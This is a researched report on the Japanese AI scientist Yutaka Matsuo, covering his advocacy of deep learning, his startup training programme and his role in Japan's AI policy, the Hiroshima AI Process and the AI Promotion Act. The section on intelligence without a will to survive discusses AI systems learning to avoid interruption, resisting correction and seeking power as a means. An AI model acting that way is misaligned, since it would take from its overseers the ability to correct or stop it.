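# Yutaka Matsuo on deep learning, AI risk and Japan's agile AI governance

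## Deep learning as Japan's industrial opportunity, up to 2022

Yutaka Matsuo, born in 1975, is a Japanese computer scientist and professor at the University of Tokyo. He has spent more than a decade urging Japanese companies to adopt deep learning, and since May 2023 he has chaired the government's main advisory bodies on AI. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn useful features from data so people don't have to specify them.

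According to the University of Tokyo's profile *Yutaka Matsuo*, he received his doctorate in 2002, held posts at a national research institute and at Stanford University, joined the Tokyo faculty as an associate professor in 2007 and became a full professor in 2019. He edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) from 2012 to 2014 and has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017. In a keynote printed in JR East Technical Review (2018), he said he and others had just launched the association to apply deep learning in industry. He has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, since June 2019 and has sat on the board of Panasonic Holdings since 2025.

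### What deep learning changed

In *人工知能の未来* (2015) (*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*), a talk at a research institute of the economy ministry, Matsuo used the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network receives each picture as 784 numbers, one for each pixel, and has ten outputs, one for each digit. Simple units joined by weighted connections link the inputs to the outputs. If the network outputs 8 for a picture of a 3, a procedure called backpropagation shifts the weights slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely next time. Matsuo compared this to an organisation that strengthens its ties to subordinates who judged correctly and loosens its ties to those who did not. After enough rounds, the weights settle and the network can read a new digit in under a second.

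None of that was new in 2015. But raw pixels gave poor results with harder pictures, such as photographs of cats, so programmers first had to decide which features of an image mattered, such as the directions in which brightness changes, and feed those to the learning program. A deep network learns the features itself. Its lower layers detect simple ones such as edges, and its higher layers combine them into complex ones such as a face.

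Matsuo opens the fifth chapter of his book *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (*Will AI Surpass Humans?*, 2015) with the event that convinced the field, a 2012 contest in which programs had to name what a photograph showed. A University of Toronto team, entering for the first time, won with a deep network. Matsuo's English slides, *Will AI surpass human intelligence?* (2016), give the error rates. Toronto's network got 16.4% wrong using only the supplied training pictures, while the best rival, which relied on hand-designed features, got 26.6% wrong. By February 2015 a Microsoft network had reached 4.9%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a human who tried the same task.

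Matsuo called deep learning the first breakthrough in AI for fifty years, and not only because it improved image recognition. Three old problems had blocked the field. People had to design the features that machine learning used. A robot sent to fetch a battery could not tell which consequences of its actions mattered, such as also moving the bomb on the same trolley (the frame problem). And a program that had stored the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes" still could not recognise a zebra, because nothing connected its words to things it had seen (the symbol grounding problem). He argued that all three were the same problem: computers could not choose how to represent the world, so people had to do it for them. In the book, he recalls being jolted when another researcher remarked in passing, at the end of a long lecture on learning methods, that making good features was the hardest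 part and that only humans could do it.

Matsuo argued that deep learning had removed the obstacle that defeated the founders of AI, so researchers should return to the founders' assumption that a program could reproduce human intelligence. The book's thesis is that there is no reason why a program should be unable to do so. The argument is incomplete, since removing one obstacle does not prove that there are no others, and Matsuo conceded in a note that image networks still relied on some built-in knowledge about images. The research direction he recommended has nevertheless done well. Ten years later, his *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025) (*Latest Trends in AI and the Development of its Ecosystem*) reported that two language models had passed the entrance examination for his own university's most selective course.

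### The argument for Japanese industry

The book began when Keita Nishiyama, an economy ministry official, asked Matsuo to explain AI in lay terms. Matsuo wrote it in about two months, and in the afterword he calls the moment perhaps Japan's last chance to turn its position around. The industrial argument he built on the book, most fully in the 2016 slides, has three steps.

Matsuo's argument starts from the observation that people do many jobs only because machines cannot see. Once cameras can interpret what they film, he argued, monitoring would cost less than 1% of what it then did, and many businesses would suddenly become feasible. He showed no calculation for the figure. In 2015 he also expected guards and other people who keep watch to become largely unnecessary within five to fifteen years. The technical part of his argument has held up. His laboratory's projects with companies now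 include finding dirt and hairs inside packaging film and spotting tiny bleeds in brain scans. These projects do not measure how much employers have saved, and his forecast about guards runs until 2030.

The second step is from recognising objects to handling them. Plants, soil and food vary in size, colour and shape, so a machine that repeats one fixed movement is of little use with them, but a machine that can see can adjust its movements. On a farm, it would first recognise which crops were ready, then learn to pick them, and finally run the harvest. Matsuo sketched the same progression for building sites, from measurement to earthworks to the whole job, and for food factories, from sorting to cutting and meat processing. He called these abilities "child AI", because any small child can recognise and grasp things, and contrasted them with "adult AI", the expert work that programmers had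 automated by writing down what experts know. He predicted that child AI would develop in the same order as children do, from recognition to action to language.

In line with that prediction, Matsuo's timeline of markets from 2014 to 2030 put self-driving cars, automated farming and delivery robots ahead of translation, and put teaching, secretarial work and support for office staff last. In fact, AI mastered language tasks before flexible physical work. In the examination that Matsuo reported in April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 374 points out of 550 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 369, against a pass mark of 368.7. In the same slides, he still presented robots that work flexibly in factories and homes as a future prospect, and listed large amounts of training data among the things they needed. Arai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2015), *人工知能の近未来* (*The Near Future of AI*), a policy journal's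 collection of expert views, had included a different expectation, with a heading in the mathematician Noriko Arai's contribution about robots replacing white-collar workers. Matsuo's contribution to the collection said that Japan, too, had a chance of winning the race to develop AI.

Matsuo saw two ways AI could spread through the economy. The first was through informational tasks such as mail, schedules and question answering, where convenience decides who wins, and he tentatively listed the American technology giants as the winners. The second was through moving and processing physical things, where reliability matters most, and he left the winners open. He argued that Japan could win here because it had strong manufacturers and an ageing population that left farms, building sites and care homes short of workers. Language would not be a barrier, since customers buy the algorithm and the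 machine. He added that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) had 3,500 members to its American counterpart's 7,000, though membership is a poor measure of research strength. In slides supplied to the Cabinet Office around 2022, Matsuo Lab argued more bluntly that Japan had no chance of winning with a plan for AI alone and should combine deep learning, as the technology of the "eye", with the hardware it was already good at. Japanese policymakers now call this field physical AI.

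Japan does have a labour shortage, and playing to a strength makes sense, but there is little evidence that Japanese manufacturers have gained the lead Matsuo hoped for. When he wanted to show officials impressive robots in April 2025, both his examples were Chinese: a walking humanoid from EngineAI, on sale for $13,700, and a four-legged machine from Unitree that can carry a person.

The weakness he foresaw on the informational route has persisted. Matsuo presented figures in 2025 showing that 52% of Japanese companies had not begun to reorganise their business around digital technology, against 21% in the United States, 19% in China and 12% in Germany. He saw this as room to grow, and multiplied each country's economic output by its share of such companies to put Japan's untapped potential at 37% of America's, although its economy is only about 15% as large. This calculation works only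 if the companies that have not changed are able to. He and others had pressed the case for AI for ten years, so the 52% could equally mean that many companies find it hard to change. Japanese suppliers would not necessarily get the business either, because foreign technology companies were also investing in Japan. Matsuo attributed this partly to the cash reserves of large Japanese firms and the low wages, by G7 standards, of the country's skilled AI staff.

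### From lecture hall to startup

Matsuo's own remedy has been to train people and have them start companies. Students usually begin with GCI, an introductory course on programming, machine learning and their use in business. Those who do well take advanced courses in subjects such as deep learning or language models, and can intern on the laboratory's joint projects with companies, where they work with real data and paying clients. Some then start their own companies, helped by entrepreneurship classes and a community of earlier founders.

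The courses grew from 139 students in the 2014 financial year to 12,480 in 2023 and 27,122 in 2024, and the laboratory planned for 70,000 in 2025. About 25 company projects were running at once. As of April 2025 the laboratory counted 35 startups. Two had listed on a stock exchange and three had been through a merger or acquisition.

The laboratory gives the registered trademark "Matsuo Lab startup" to companies that its alumni founded or that it supported, after selecting them for technical and commercial promise. The total of 35 therefore leaves out ventures that were not selected, so one cannot calculate a success rate from it. It is also small compared with 27,000 students a year, though most people who take an introductory course have no plan to start a company. The student figures are better evidence for a wide supply of people with basic AI skills than for a new industrial base.

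Matsuo has tried to extend the model beyond Tokyo through Japan's technical colleges, which teach engineering from about age fifteen. Their students compete in an annual contest to build a device that uses deep learning, and venture capitalists judge the entries by what they would be worth as companies. The judges valued the 2024 winner, a device to counter phone fraud, at 400 million yen. Matsuo proposes that the companies that follow start small, by adapting AI systems for local firms that find Tokyo's big IT vendors too expensive, at a few hundred thousand yen each. They would work up to contracts of 10 or 20 million yen, with the regional bank or power company as an investor, and consider a stock market listing once their sales reach several hundred million. One such startup, wavelogy, has begun trials with the cities of Nagasaki and Utsunomiya that use AI to find leaks in water pipes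 by sound.

### Company and government posts

By 2015 Matsuo sat on study groups at both the economy and communications ministries. He joined the government's council on competition in digital markets around the time he joined SoftBank's board. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) lists him as an independent officer who meets the company-law conditions for an outside director. Those conditions cover a director's ties to the company, not public office.

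Matsuo was both a SoftBank director and chair of the government's AI Strategy Council when he wrote *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense* (2025), a message to SoftBank's investors ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). In it he called the logic of Japan's new AI law "fundamentally sound" and defended SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. Some shareholders had questioned the price, and he answered that OpenAI's speed and the fame of ChatGPT gave it a lead that rivals would struggle to close. He wrote that his task as a director was to balance the ambition of SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, with careful scrutiny on the shareholders' behalf. The criticism he answered was about the investment, not about his holding both posts.

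### Intelligence without a will to survive

In his 2015 book, Matsuo briefly addresses the fear that AI will conquer humanity and concludes that, for now, there is no need to worry. He writes that nobody had proposed even a faintly plausible way for an AI to start reproducing itself, and that an AI able to redesign itself was so far off that researchers had no idea where to begin.

Matsuo explained his reasoning for this in his June 2015 talk. He described a human being as intelligence plus life. Intelligence finds good means to a given end. The ends come from self-preservation and self-replication, which living things have because the ones without them died out. Machines did not evolve this way, so they pursue the purposes that people give them and remain a subsystem of human society. He therefore thought attention should go to who sets those purposes. The two dangers he named were people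 with bad intentions and a private organisation, such as an American IT company, gaining a monopoly of the technology.

The main objection applies even if Matsuo is right about instincts. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, has more resources and cannot be corrected. It may therefore seek power as a means, without wanting power or survival for its own sake. Matsuo's distinction between ends and means does not remove this danger, because the danger comes from the choice of means, at which he expects machines to excel.

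A year later, he and his colleagues on JSAI's ethics committee came close to this point in *人工知能と倫理* (*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*) (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016). They reported that nearly all the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk, and cited Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning, for the view that people were confusing intelligence with traits that humans owe to evolution. But they also described Google DeepMind research on how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruption, and said that experts, too, could see a genuine danger there. A system that learns to avoid interruption has acquired something that works like self-preservation without having evolved. A footnote gives an example of a badly designed goal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine turns even people into paper clips because its only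 goal is to make more of them. The article does not relate these cases to the claim about evolution.

Matsuo hedged in the book, warning that experts tend to underestimate their own technology and ought to think through the worst cases and list possible responses. He was also helping to run a study group whose stated aim was AI at the human level and beyond. He later wrote a preprint, *Life revolution scenario*, with Hiroshi Yamakawa, another of the group's organisers. They argue that the danger of humans losing their dominant position to a superior AI cannot be ignored, and propose handing control of technology to a society of digital life forms. This is only a scenario, and it is unclear how much of it Matsuo would defend alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the book's advice not to worry.

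### The 2017 ethical guidelines

JSAI founded its ethics committee in 2014 with Matsuo as its first chair. The members included a science fiction novelist and a science writer as well as researchers. The committee decided to draft a code partly because it worried that people outside the field might issue something like "three laws of AI" without proper thought, and that ethics would become a tool of politics or marketing, according to its presentation *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016) (*What Is the JSAI Ethics Committee?*). It published a draft in June 2016, took comments from members and the public, and revised it that December. The society's board approved the revised code in 2017.

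*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) has nine articles. Most cover the usual contents of a professional code, such as respect for privacy and honesty about technical limits, but two go further. Under Article 5, members acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control. Article 7 requires them to warn all of society if they identify a potential danger, and protects those who report misuse. On fairness, members must recognise that AI may create new inequality and discrimination. The guidelines don't mention gender, although the society's journal had caused an uproar while Matsuo was editor by showing a female robot doing the cleaning on its cover. He admitted in the book that the choice had lacked thought.

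Article 9 is unusual because it requires AI itself to follow the guidelines if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". This seems at odds with the book, where Matsuo had written that the first thing to discuss was the ethics of the people who make and use AI, rather than the ethics that AI should have. In a statement as committee chair, Matsuo (2017) said the article was meant to provoke discussion of what membership in society would mean for a machine, in a country where people had grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon.

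In the same statement, Matsuo wrote that he wanted the guidelines to open a conversation with the public. He quoted with approval a panellist who had praised the society for making it known that AI researchers were not mad scientists. There was no pressing plan to check papers or research projects against the articles. If most of the public and most of the society's members came to want a working procedure, he wrote, the committee would revise the guidelines through further dialogue.

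## Generative AI, the AI Strategy Council and the Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 to 2024

On February 17, 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Matsuo told an AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) that large language models would probably have "some" effect on almost all white-collar work. These models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Matsuo did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, but he expected people to notice changes around them within two or three years. His earlier forecasts had put support for office staff among the last markets that AI would reach. He suggested that search engines might disappear, because people prefer an answer to a list of pages, and that companies could retrain the technology behind ChatGPT to advise on law, accounting or medicine.

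He proposed three strategies to the party. The first was for Japan to build its own large models. Something like ChatGPT would cost tens of billions of yen, and the leaders would be further ahead by the time it was built, but he still thought the price was low and the opportunity would be brief. The second was for Japanese firms to build services on foreign models, which he called the minimum, though they would keep paying fees to the models' owners. The third was for companies that had never digitised properly to give computers instructions in plain language, which might let them skip a stage of digitisation, much as parts of Africa had gone straight to mobile phones.

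The project team quoted Matsuo at the start of its draft white paper that March, but went beyond his slides on regulation. Since 2019 Japan had relied on soft law, guidelines and principles with no legal penalties. The team warned that the risks of a framework wholly unlike Europe's and America's would eventually outweigh the benefits. It asked the government to consider measures, including legislation, against serious human rights abuses, threats to national security and interference in democracy. It also wanted Japan to use its 2023 G7 presidency to help shape international rules.

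### Matsuo's submission to the AI Strategy Council

The government's new AI Strategy Council began work on May 11, 2023, with Matsuo as chair. A team of officials from several ministries, led by Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Hideki Murai, worked alongside it. Matsuo also gave the council a two-page submission on risk, development and use. In it he called generative AI a new industrial revolution and wrote that balancing its development and use against its risks was "extremely important".

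Matsuo wanted Japan's approach to AI risk to build on the principles for "human-centric" AI that the government had adopted in 2019. He wrote that Japan should not tolerate misuse or crime and should respond to threats to its social systems. He asked which problems existing law could and could not handle, and called for a system that could respond quickly to unknown risks. He also proposed that ministries educate the public and that Japan explain its policy abroad as well as debate it at home. He did not say who should look for gaps in the law or what the government should do about them.

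His requests on development were more specific. He described computing power and data as the infrastructure of AI, and asked the state to help pay for the specialised chips that train models. He wanted private data centres and ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research, to grow substantially, with some capacity reserved for universities. He also wanted public bodies to supply data. Over time, he proposed, the state would concentrate its support on the companies and organisations that had proved they could build models. That would limit waste, but it would also favour whoever got computing power early, since organisations need it to prove they can train large models.

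To put AI to use, Matsuo proposed separate models for medicine, finance, law, public administration and manufacturing. The government would adopt AI first, as an example to smaller companies, and regional universities and technical colleges would train people. But he also wrote that experts disagreed about whether specialised models would survive or one enormous model would dominate every field. If one model did dominate, Japan's sector models would lose much of their purpose, though the data collected for them might keep its value. He expected public training data to run out before long, which would make private data worth more.

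He also expected models to learn to operate browsers and other software, and eventually to handle office tasks that take people days or weeks. He thought an early Japanese lead in this area could help manufacturers, because robots must also learn to choose actions.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

On May 26, 2023, the council published a "tentative summary" of the issues. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the summary focused more on the risks of generative AI than earlier Japanese strategies had, but still favoured voluntary efforts by business. In June the council told the communications and economy ministries to merge their separate AI guidelines and update them for generative AI.

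Chizuru Suga, an economy ministry official, later said that the two ministries put more than 100 experts on one mailing list and worked through drafts of the guidelines with them, drawing on the international talks then under way. The council first discussed a draft at the end of 2023, and the ministries revised it after public comments. The council's members approved the guidelines in writing in April 2024, according to the minutes of its May 22 meeting (AI戦略会議, 2024). The ministries published the first version on April 19.

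The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary and apply to companies that develop, provide or use AI. CSIS argued that this approach can work in Japan because most businesses accept official norms even without penalties. The same report noted that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that people with bad intentions will ignore them. The second problem matters for Matsuo's approach because his submission listed misuse and crime first among the dangers. Japan still relies on its existing laws to deal with them.

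### The Hiroshima AI Process

The international talks had begun in May 2023 at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where the leaders agreed to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort to set rules for advanced AI (Arab News, 2023). Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had proposed it. Ministers did much of the work, and on October 30 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct. They told ministers to complete a policy framework by the end of the year with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and good practice.

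The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands the principles into eleven more detailed actions. The code is voluntary, and developers are meant to match their effort to the risk. Under the code, they should test systems and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should share information about incidents, disclose how they manage risk, and protect their models against theft. Where feasible, they should help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. They should also prioritise safety research and problems such as climate change and health, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

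The AI Strategy Council's job was domestic. It discussed the Hiroshima AI Process as part of Japan's overall AI policy and approved guidelines that drew on it, but it did not write the G7's principles or code. Masakazu Toyoda, chairman of the Japan Economic Foundation, overstated its part in April 2024 when he introduced Matsuo as chair of the council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process". In their statement, the G7 leaders credited "relevant ministers" with the progress up to October 2023, and the council received the finished statement among the papers for its sixth meeting. Suga, who spoke at the same event as Toyoda, attributed the initiative to Kishida. He attributed the trust that Japan enjoyed as G7 chair mainly to the communications ministry's years of work on AI in international bodies.

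Japan continued to recruit supporters. In May 2024 Kishida announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, which adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the civil society group CAIDP. CAIDP belongs to the process's network of partners.

The code had no way of showing whether companies were following it, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor its use. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* describes a trial that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The finished reporting framework opened in February 2025. The first batch of answers, published that April, came from 19 companies, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

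A participating organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once a year. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full and may list the organisation under the process's brand, which does not certify compliance. It can remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. Because staff do not routinely check the substance, the OECD would usually rely on others to discover inaccurate information or conduct that contradicts a report.

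On May 28, 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that operate software and which Matsuo had anticipated in 2023. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it.

By November 30, 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 published since the start of October. They came from about 45 organisations, because many reported in both rounds. Those that reported twice include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and a preparatory school in South Korea. France had the most reports in the new round, with ten, followed by Japan with eight and the United States with seven. No report came from a Chinese company. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Mistral AI had pledged in May to use the new version but did not yet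 have a new report on the list. Perset and Fialho Esposito used 20 of the early reports to examine how organisations identify and manage risk. The framework has made it easier to compare what companies say about their practices, but it provides much weaker evidence of what they actually do.

### The April 2024 roundtable

Toyoda introduced an online discussion between Matsuo, Suga and Akiko Murakami on April 4, 2024. Murakami was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan and had just become the first head of the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government had founded that February to evaluate AI safety.

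Toyoda first asked about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo declined to start there because it would take the discussion off course. He said industry could already do a great deal with existing generative AI and should concentrate on that. He also expected the technology to spread throughout society within five to twenty years, with several more major breakthroughs on the way. Such breakthroughs would make the question about the singularity urgent, so his choice of starting point is harder to defend as a complete answer.

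When Toyoda asked about the dangers, Matsuo said two technical problems needed research. Developers had to be clearer about the data their models learned from, and they needed better guardrails to stop models from producing dangerous or discriminatory output. He did not discuss loss of human control over AI.

He said the EU favored strong regulation and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and the UK were striking a balance. He praised Japan's policy and urged governments to think about what would help the economy, since many of them also used AI policy for political display. He did not say which rules put Japan in the middle. Japan's general approach to AI was voluntary at that point, so on binding law alone it was much closer to the United States than to the EU.

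Murakami, not Matsuo, argued for guidelines over law, and she presented this as her personal opinion. Because a law takes time to come into force, she said, rigid rules would struggle to keep up with the technology. She preferred guidelines that set out the government's current thinking and change as companies and researchers report back. Her position closely resembles agile governance, the Japanese doctrine of keeping goals fixed while revising rules in short cycles with industry. Guidelines are faster than laws, but by less than she implied. The business guidelines took ten months from the council's instruction to publication, and a law can also leave technical details to rules that officials update more often.

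Matsuo was blunter about Japan's competitive position, saying the country was "completely behind" in digital technology and that most of the products its people used came from abroad. In the Japanese transcript, he compares the situation to shogi, or Japanese chess, where a losing player has no clear route to victory because the stronger side uses each advantage to build the next. The "strategy of the loser" is to keep playing the best available move and wait for an opening. He thought a change of administration in the United States might provide one.

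The comparison helps explain a policy that supports computing power, domestic models and adoption together rather than betting on a single breakthrough. Its weakness is that it fits almost any result short of collapse. In April Matsuo said only that Japan had not fallen much further behind the leaders, and would not claim that the gap was narrowing. Seven weeks later, according to Murai, he told the council that a position of 20 to 80 had become 30 to 70. The minutes give no basis for the figures. Murai repeated them with approval, but added that Japan's capacity to develop AI was still inadequate and that he feared it lagged in using AI too.

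### Legal uncertainty and official precedents

Matsuo's most detailed complaint at the roundtable was about how Japanese organisations handle legal doubt. Suppose a company trains a language model on text after filtering out personal information. No filter is perfect, so some may remain. If that makes the model itself personal information, the company must handle the whole model under the rules for personal data. A lawyer asked whether it does can only answer that it is possible. The same reasoning applies to practically every large language model, and the employee in charge, who does not want to be responsible for a breach, stops the project.

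His other example was a company that rents computers in Singapore to train a model and is unsure whether Singapore's copyright law applies. He considered the actual risk close to zero, but the work became difficult if a lawyer answered "possibly".

Matsuo wanted the government to supply precedents. A state-funded project would face the question first, lawyers would give an opinion on how the project had handled it, and others could then follow. In his May 2024 slides to the council, Matsuo added that the authorities should formally endorse such opinions where necessary. Employees could then point to a precedent or guideline instead of taking responsibility themselves.

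This would help when the legal risk is remote and caution is the main obstacle, but it would help less when the doubt is justified. An official example does not bind a court, and if a model reveals someone's medical history, that person is harmed whether or not the developer followed a precedent. Matsuo also did not say who should be responsible when a precedent turns out to be wrong. At the council's May meeting, one member, unnamed in the AI戦略会議 minutes, said that businesses should not have to operate in a legal grey area and wanted proper discussion of the rules. Another warned that as policy became more specific, the government would need more in-house experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it.

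### The economic case in May 2024

The same slides set out how Matsuo thought Japan could make money from generative AI. He argued that, through the council, Japan had moved as fast on AI policy as any other country over the past year. The government's AI budget had risen 44% to 164 billion yen, and the state was paying between a third and half of what major providers spent on computing facilities. He now wanted this work to lead to industry using AI. He estimated, as he would again in 2025, that Japan had 37% as much room for digitalisation as the United States. He argued that foreign companies were taking an interest because Japan's ageing population created a need for AI and people there worried less about unemployment than people elsewhere. Japan also had the third-largest number of ChatGPT users.

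In medicine, he proposed using language models to link hospitals whose record systems are incompatible. This incompatibility had kept Japan from exploiting its medical data. A model can translate each supplier's format into a common one. He reported that this already worked well for differences in how systems recorded addresses or sex, and to some extent for disease names drawn from different classifications.

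Matsuo proposed that Japan lead a platform for pooling robot data, returning to his older argument that the country should combine AI with its strength in hardware. Google DeepMind and 21 research institutions had already done something similar, pooling more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pooled data outperformed models trained on the separate datasets, and its skills carried over to some extent between different machines. Under Matsuo's proposal, companies would contribute records of what their robots saw and did, and use the resulting model to control their machines. Better models would attract more users, who would bring more data. However, the plan depended on rivals sharing data, and Murakami had said at the roundtable that Japanese companies were very bad at cooperating even where they did not compete.

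He suggested that Japan join a Singaporean programme to build a language model for Southeast Asia. The programme had a budget of 70 million Singapore dollars over two years. Japan would contribute computing power and developers, and the model would include Japanese. Japanese companies could then sell services across the region more easily. He also suggested that data centres could train models when wind and solar plants produced more power than the grid needed, since a training run can stop and resume from a saved point.

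Matsuo offered these as examples for discussion and did not estimate what they would earn. Comments at the meeting suggested that adoption would be the harder problem. One member reported that large companies were using generative AI a fair amount while small ones had barely begun, even though many of the tools were cheap and needed little expertise. Murai said he often heard people say they did not use AI because they did not understand it.

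## From a proposed binding law to the AI Promotion Act, 2024 to 2025

At the same meeting in May 2024, officials gave the council a paper on whether Japan needed hard law for AI, meaning binding statutes and regulations. A year later parliament passed an AI law, but it had no penalties. Matsuo chaired both bodies that advised on the law, though agile governance, the doctrine behind it, came from other people.

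### Agile governance

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer, wrote several white papers on agile governance while he worked at the economy ministry. In an interview, CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), he described agile governance as the idea that the whole social system needs to be updated continuously and flexibly because the world is complex and changes fast. According to Habuka, the ministry applied this idea to AI in a 2021 white paper. There it argued that law could not keep up with AI, so the government should issue non-binding guidance, write it with companies and other parties, and keep revising it.

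The doctrine describes a cycle of six steps. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. It analyses the risks, such as wrongly rejecting people from one district. It sets a goal, perhaps a limit on the difference in error rates between groups. It designs safeguards, such as a human review of every refusal, and then operates the system. It evaluates the results against the goal and revises whatever fell short. If the technology or the law has changed, the bank goes back to the risk analysis. The government is meant to treat its own guidelines and statutes the same way, keeping broad goals such as safety and fairness while it changes how it pursues them.

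The bank is still regulated. It must obey financial and privacy law, and under the doctrine it should be able to explain its goals and results to outsiders. But the cycle does not specify who checks those results or what happens to a company that skips a step.

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), which Matsuo chaired, held a session on agile governance in February 2022. JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022) summarises talks by Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, and Teruka Sumiya of the World Economic Forum. Yanagawa argued that companies know more about new technology than legislators do, so the private sector should lead the drafting of guidelines and lawmakers should learn from them. He also warned that a single company whose rules became law might gain a monopoly. Sumiya listed unsolved problems, including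 who should decide the evaluation criteria and how.

### The retreat from binding rules

For a few months in 2024, Japan seemed to be moving away from this approach. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka cites a concept paper that the ruling LDP issued in February and a paper that went to Matsuo's council (AI戦略会議) in May. Both recommended new regulation for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. The government's AI Strategy Team, not the council, wrote the May paper, which had a separate part on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Council members supported the team's plan to use soft law as far as possible and consider legal rules for high-risk AI. One member told the council meeting that people were arguing about different things because nobody had yet settled what "high risk"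 meant or which rules would suit it.

The AI Policy Study Group took up the question on August 2, 2024, with Matsuo as chair and Akiko Murakami of Japan AISI as his deputy. Its members included legal scholars, lawyers, a consumer adviser, employees of NEC, Fujitsu and NTT, and the executive director of Matsuo's deep learning association. Prime Minister Kishida gave the group four principles: combine safety with innovation, design rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, stay compatible with international guidelines, and have the government buy and use AI properly.

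The members disagreed about binding rules, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the Cabinet Office's minutes, which do not name the speakers. One proposed that developers of AI models report serious incidents and report regularly on how they manage risk, while the state monitored them. Another wanted legal controls on fraud. A third said that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan. Matsuo took no side. He said that safety needed both technical and institutional work, that AI's speed made it important to balance risk against innovation, and that good rules could improve society or Japan's competitiveness. He also passed on council members' request for a legal basis that could start small, so long as it did not come too late.

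By December the group had met six times and heard from about 15 experts and organisations. Its draft interim report dropped the idea of special rules for large models. Japan would rely first on existing laws and companies' voluntary efforts, and a new law without sanctions would strengthen coordination within the government and let it gather information. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the two bodies that Matsuo chaired, explained in their summary that AI could contribute greatly to Japan's development, but that the country lagged in developing and using it and many people felt uneasy about it. According to Habuka, the report gave another reason, which was that Japanese companies are so compliant that new regulation might deter them from AI altogether. The group also thought that any future rules should depend on actual risk rather than a model's size.

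Matsuo presented the draft to Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba on December 26. According to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he said that Japan should take essential measures but avoid excessive regulation that would hold back innovation. Existing safety rules would cover medical devices and self-driving cars, and would be revised as these used more AI. For other risks, including those of large general-purpose models, the state would write guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main developers were doing. At the end of the meeting, he said it had struck him that this was not a simple choice between hard and soft law, and that Japan might have the most advanced system in the world. He pointed to the government's "certain" power to investigate and its requests to companies for information.

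Habuka attributes the change of course partly to politics. Donald Trump had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, European leaders worried that they had over-regulated, and the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. But Trump did not repeal the order until January 2025, almost four weeks after the Japanese draft appeared, so only his election and his promise to repeal it could have influenced the draft.

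The public consultation did not change the direction either. It drew 4,557 comments from 1,868 individuals and 38 organisations. About three-quarters of the individuals' comments were about subjects such as false information and regulation, while organisations often asked the government not to go too far with investigations or certification. Officials updated the report's examples and added labour law and the law on suicide prevention to its list of relevant statutes, but told members that the substance was the same, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The two bodies adopted the report at a meeting on February 4, 2025, where one member said that the state's duty to protect lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Matsuo's own remarks were limited to thanks and procedure. Habuka, who otherwise found the report reasonable, criticised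 the study group for discussing policy behind closed doors and wanted an open process in future.

### How the AI Promotion Act works

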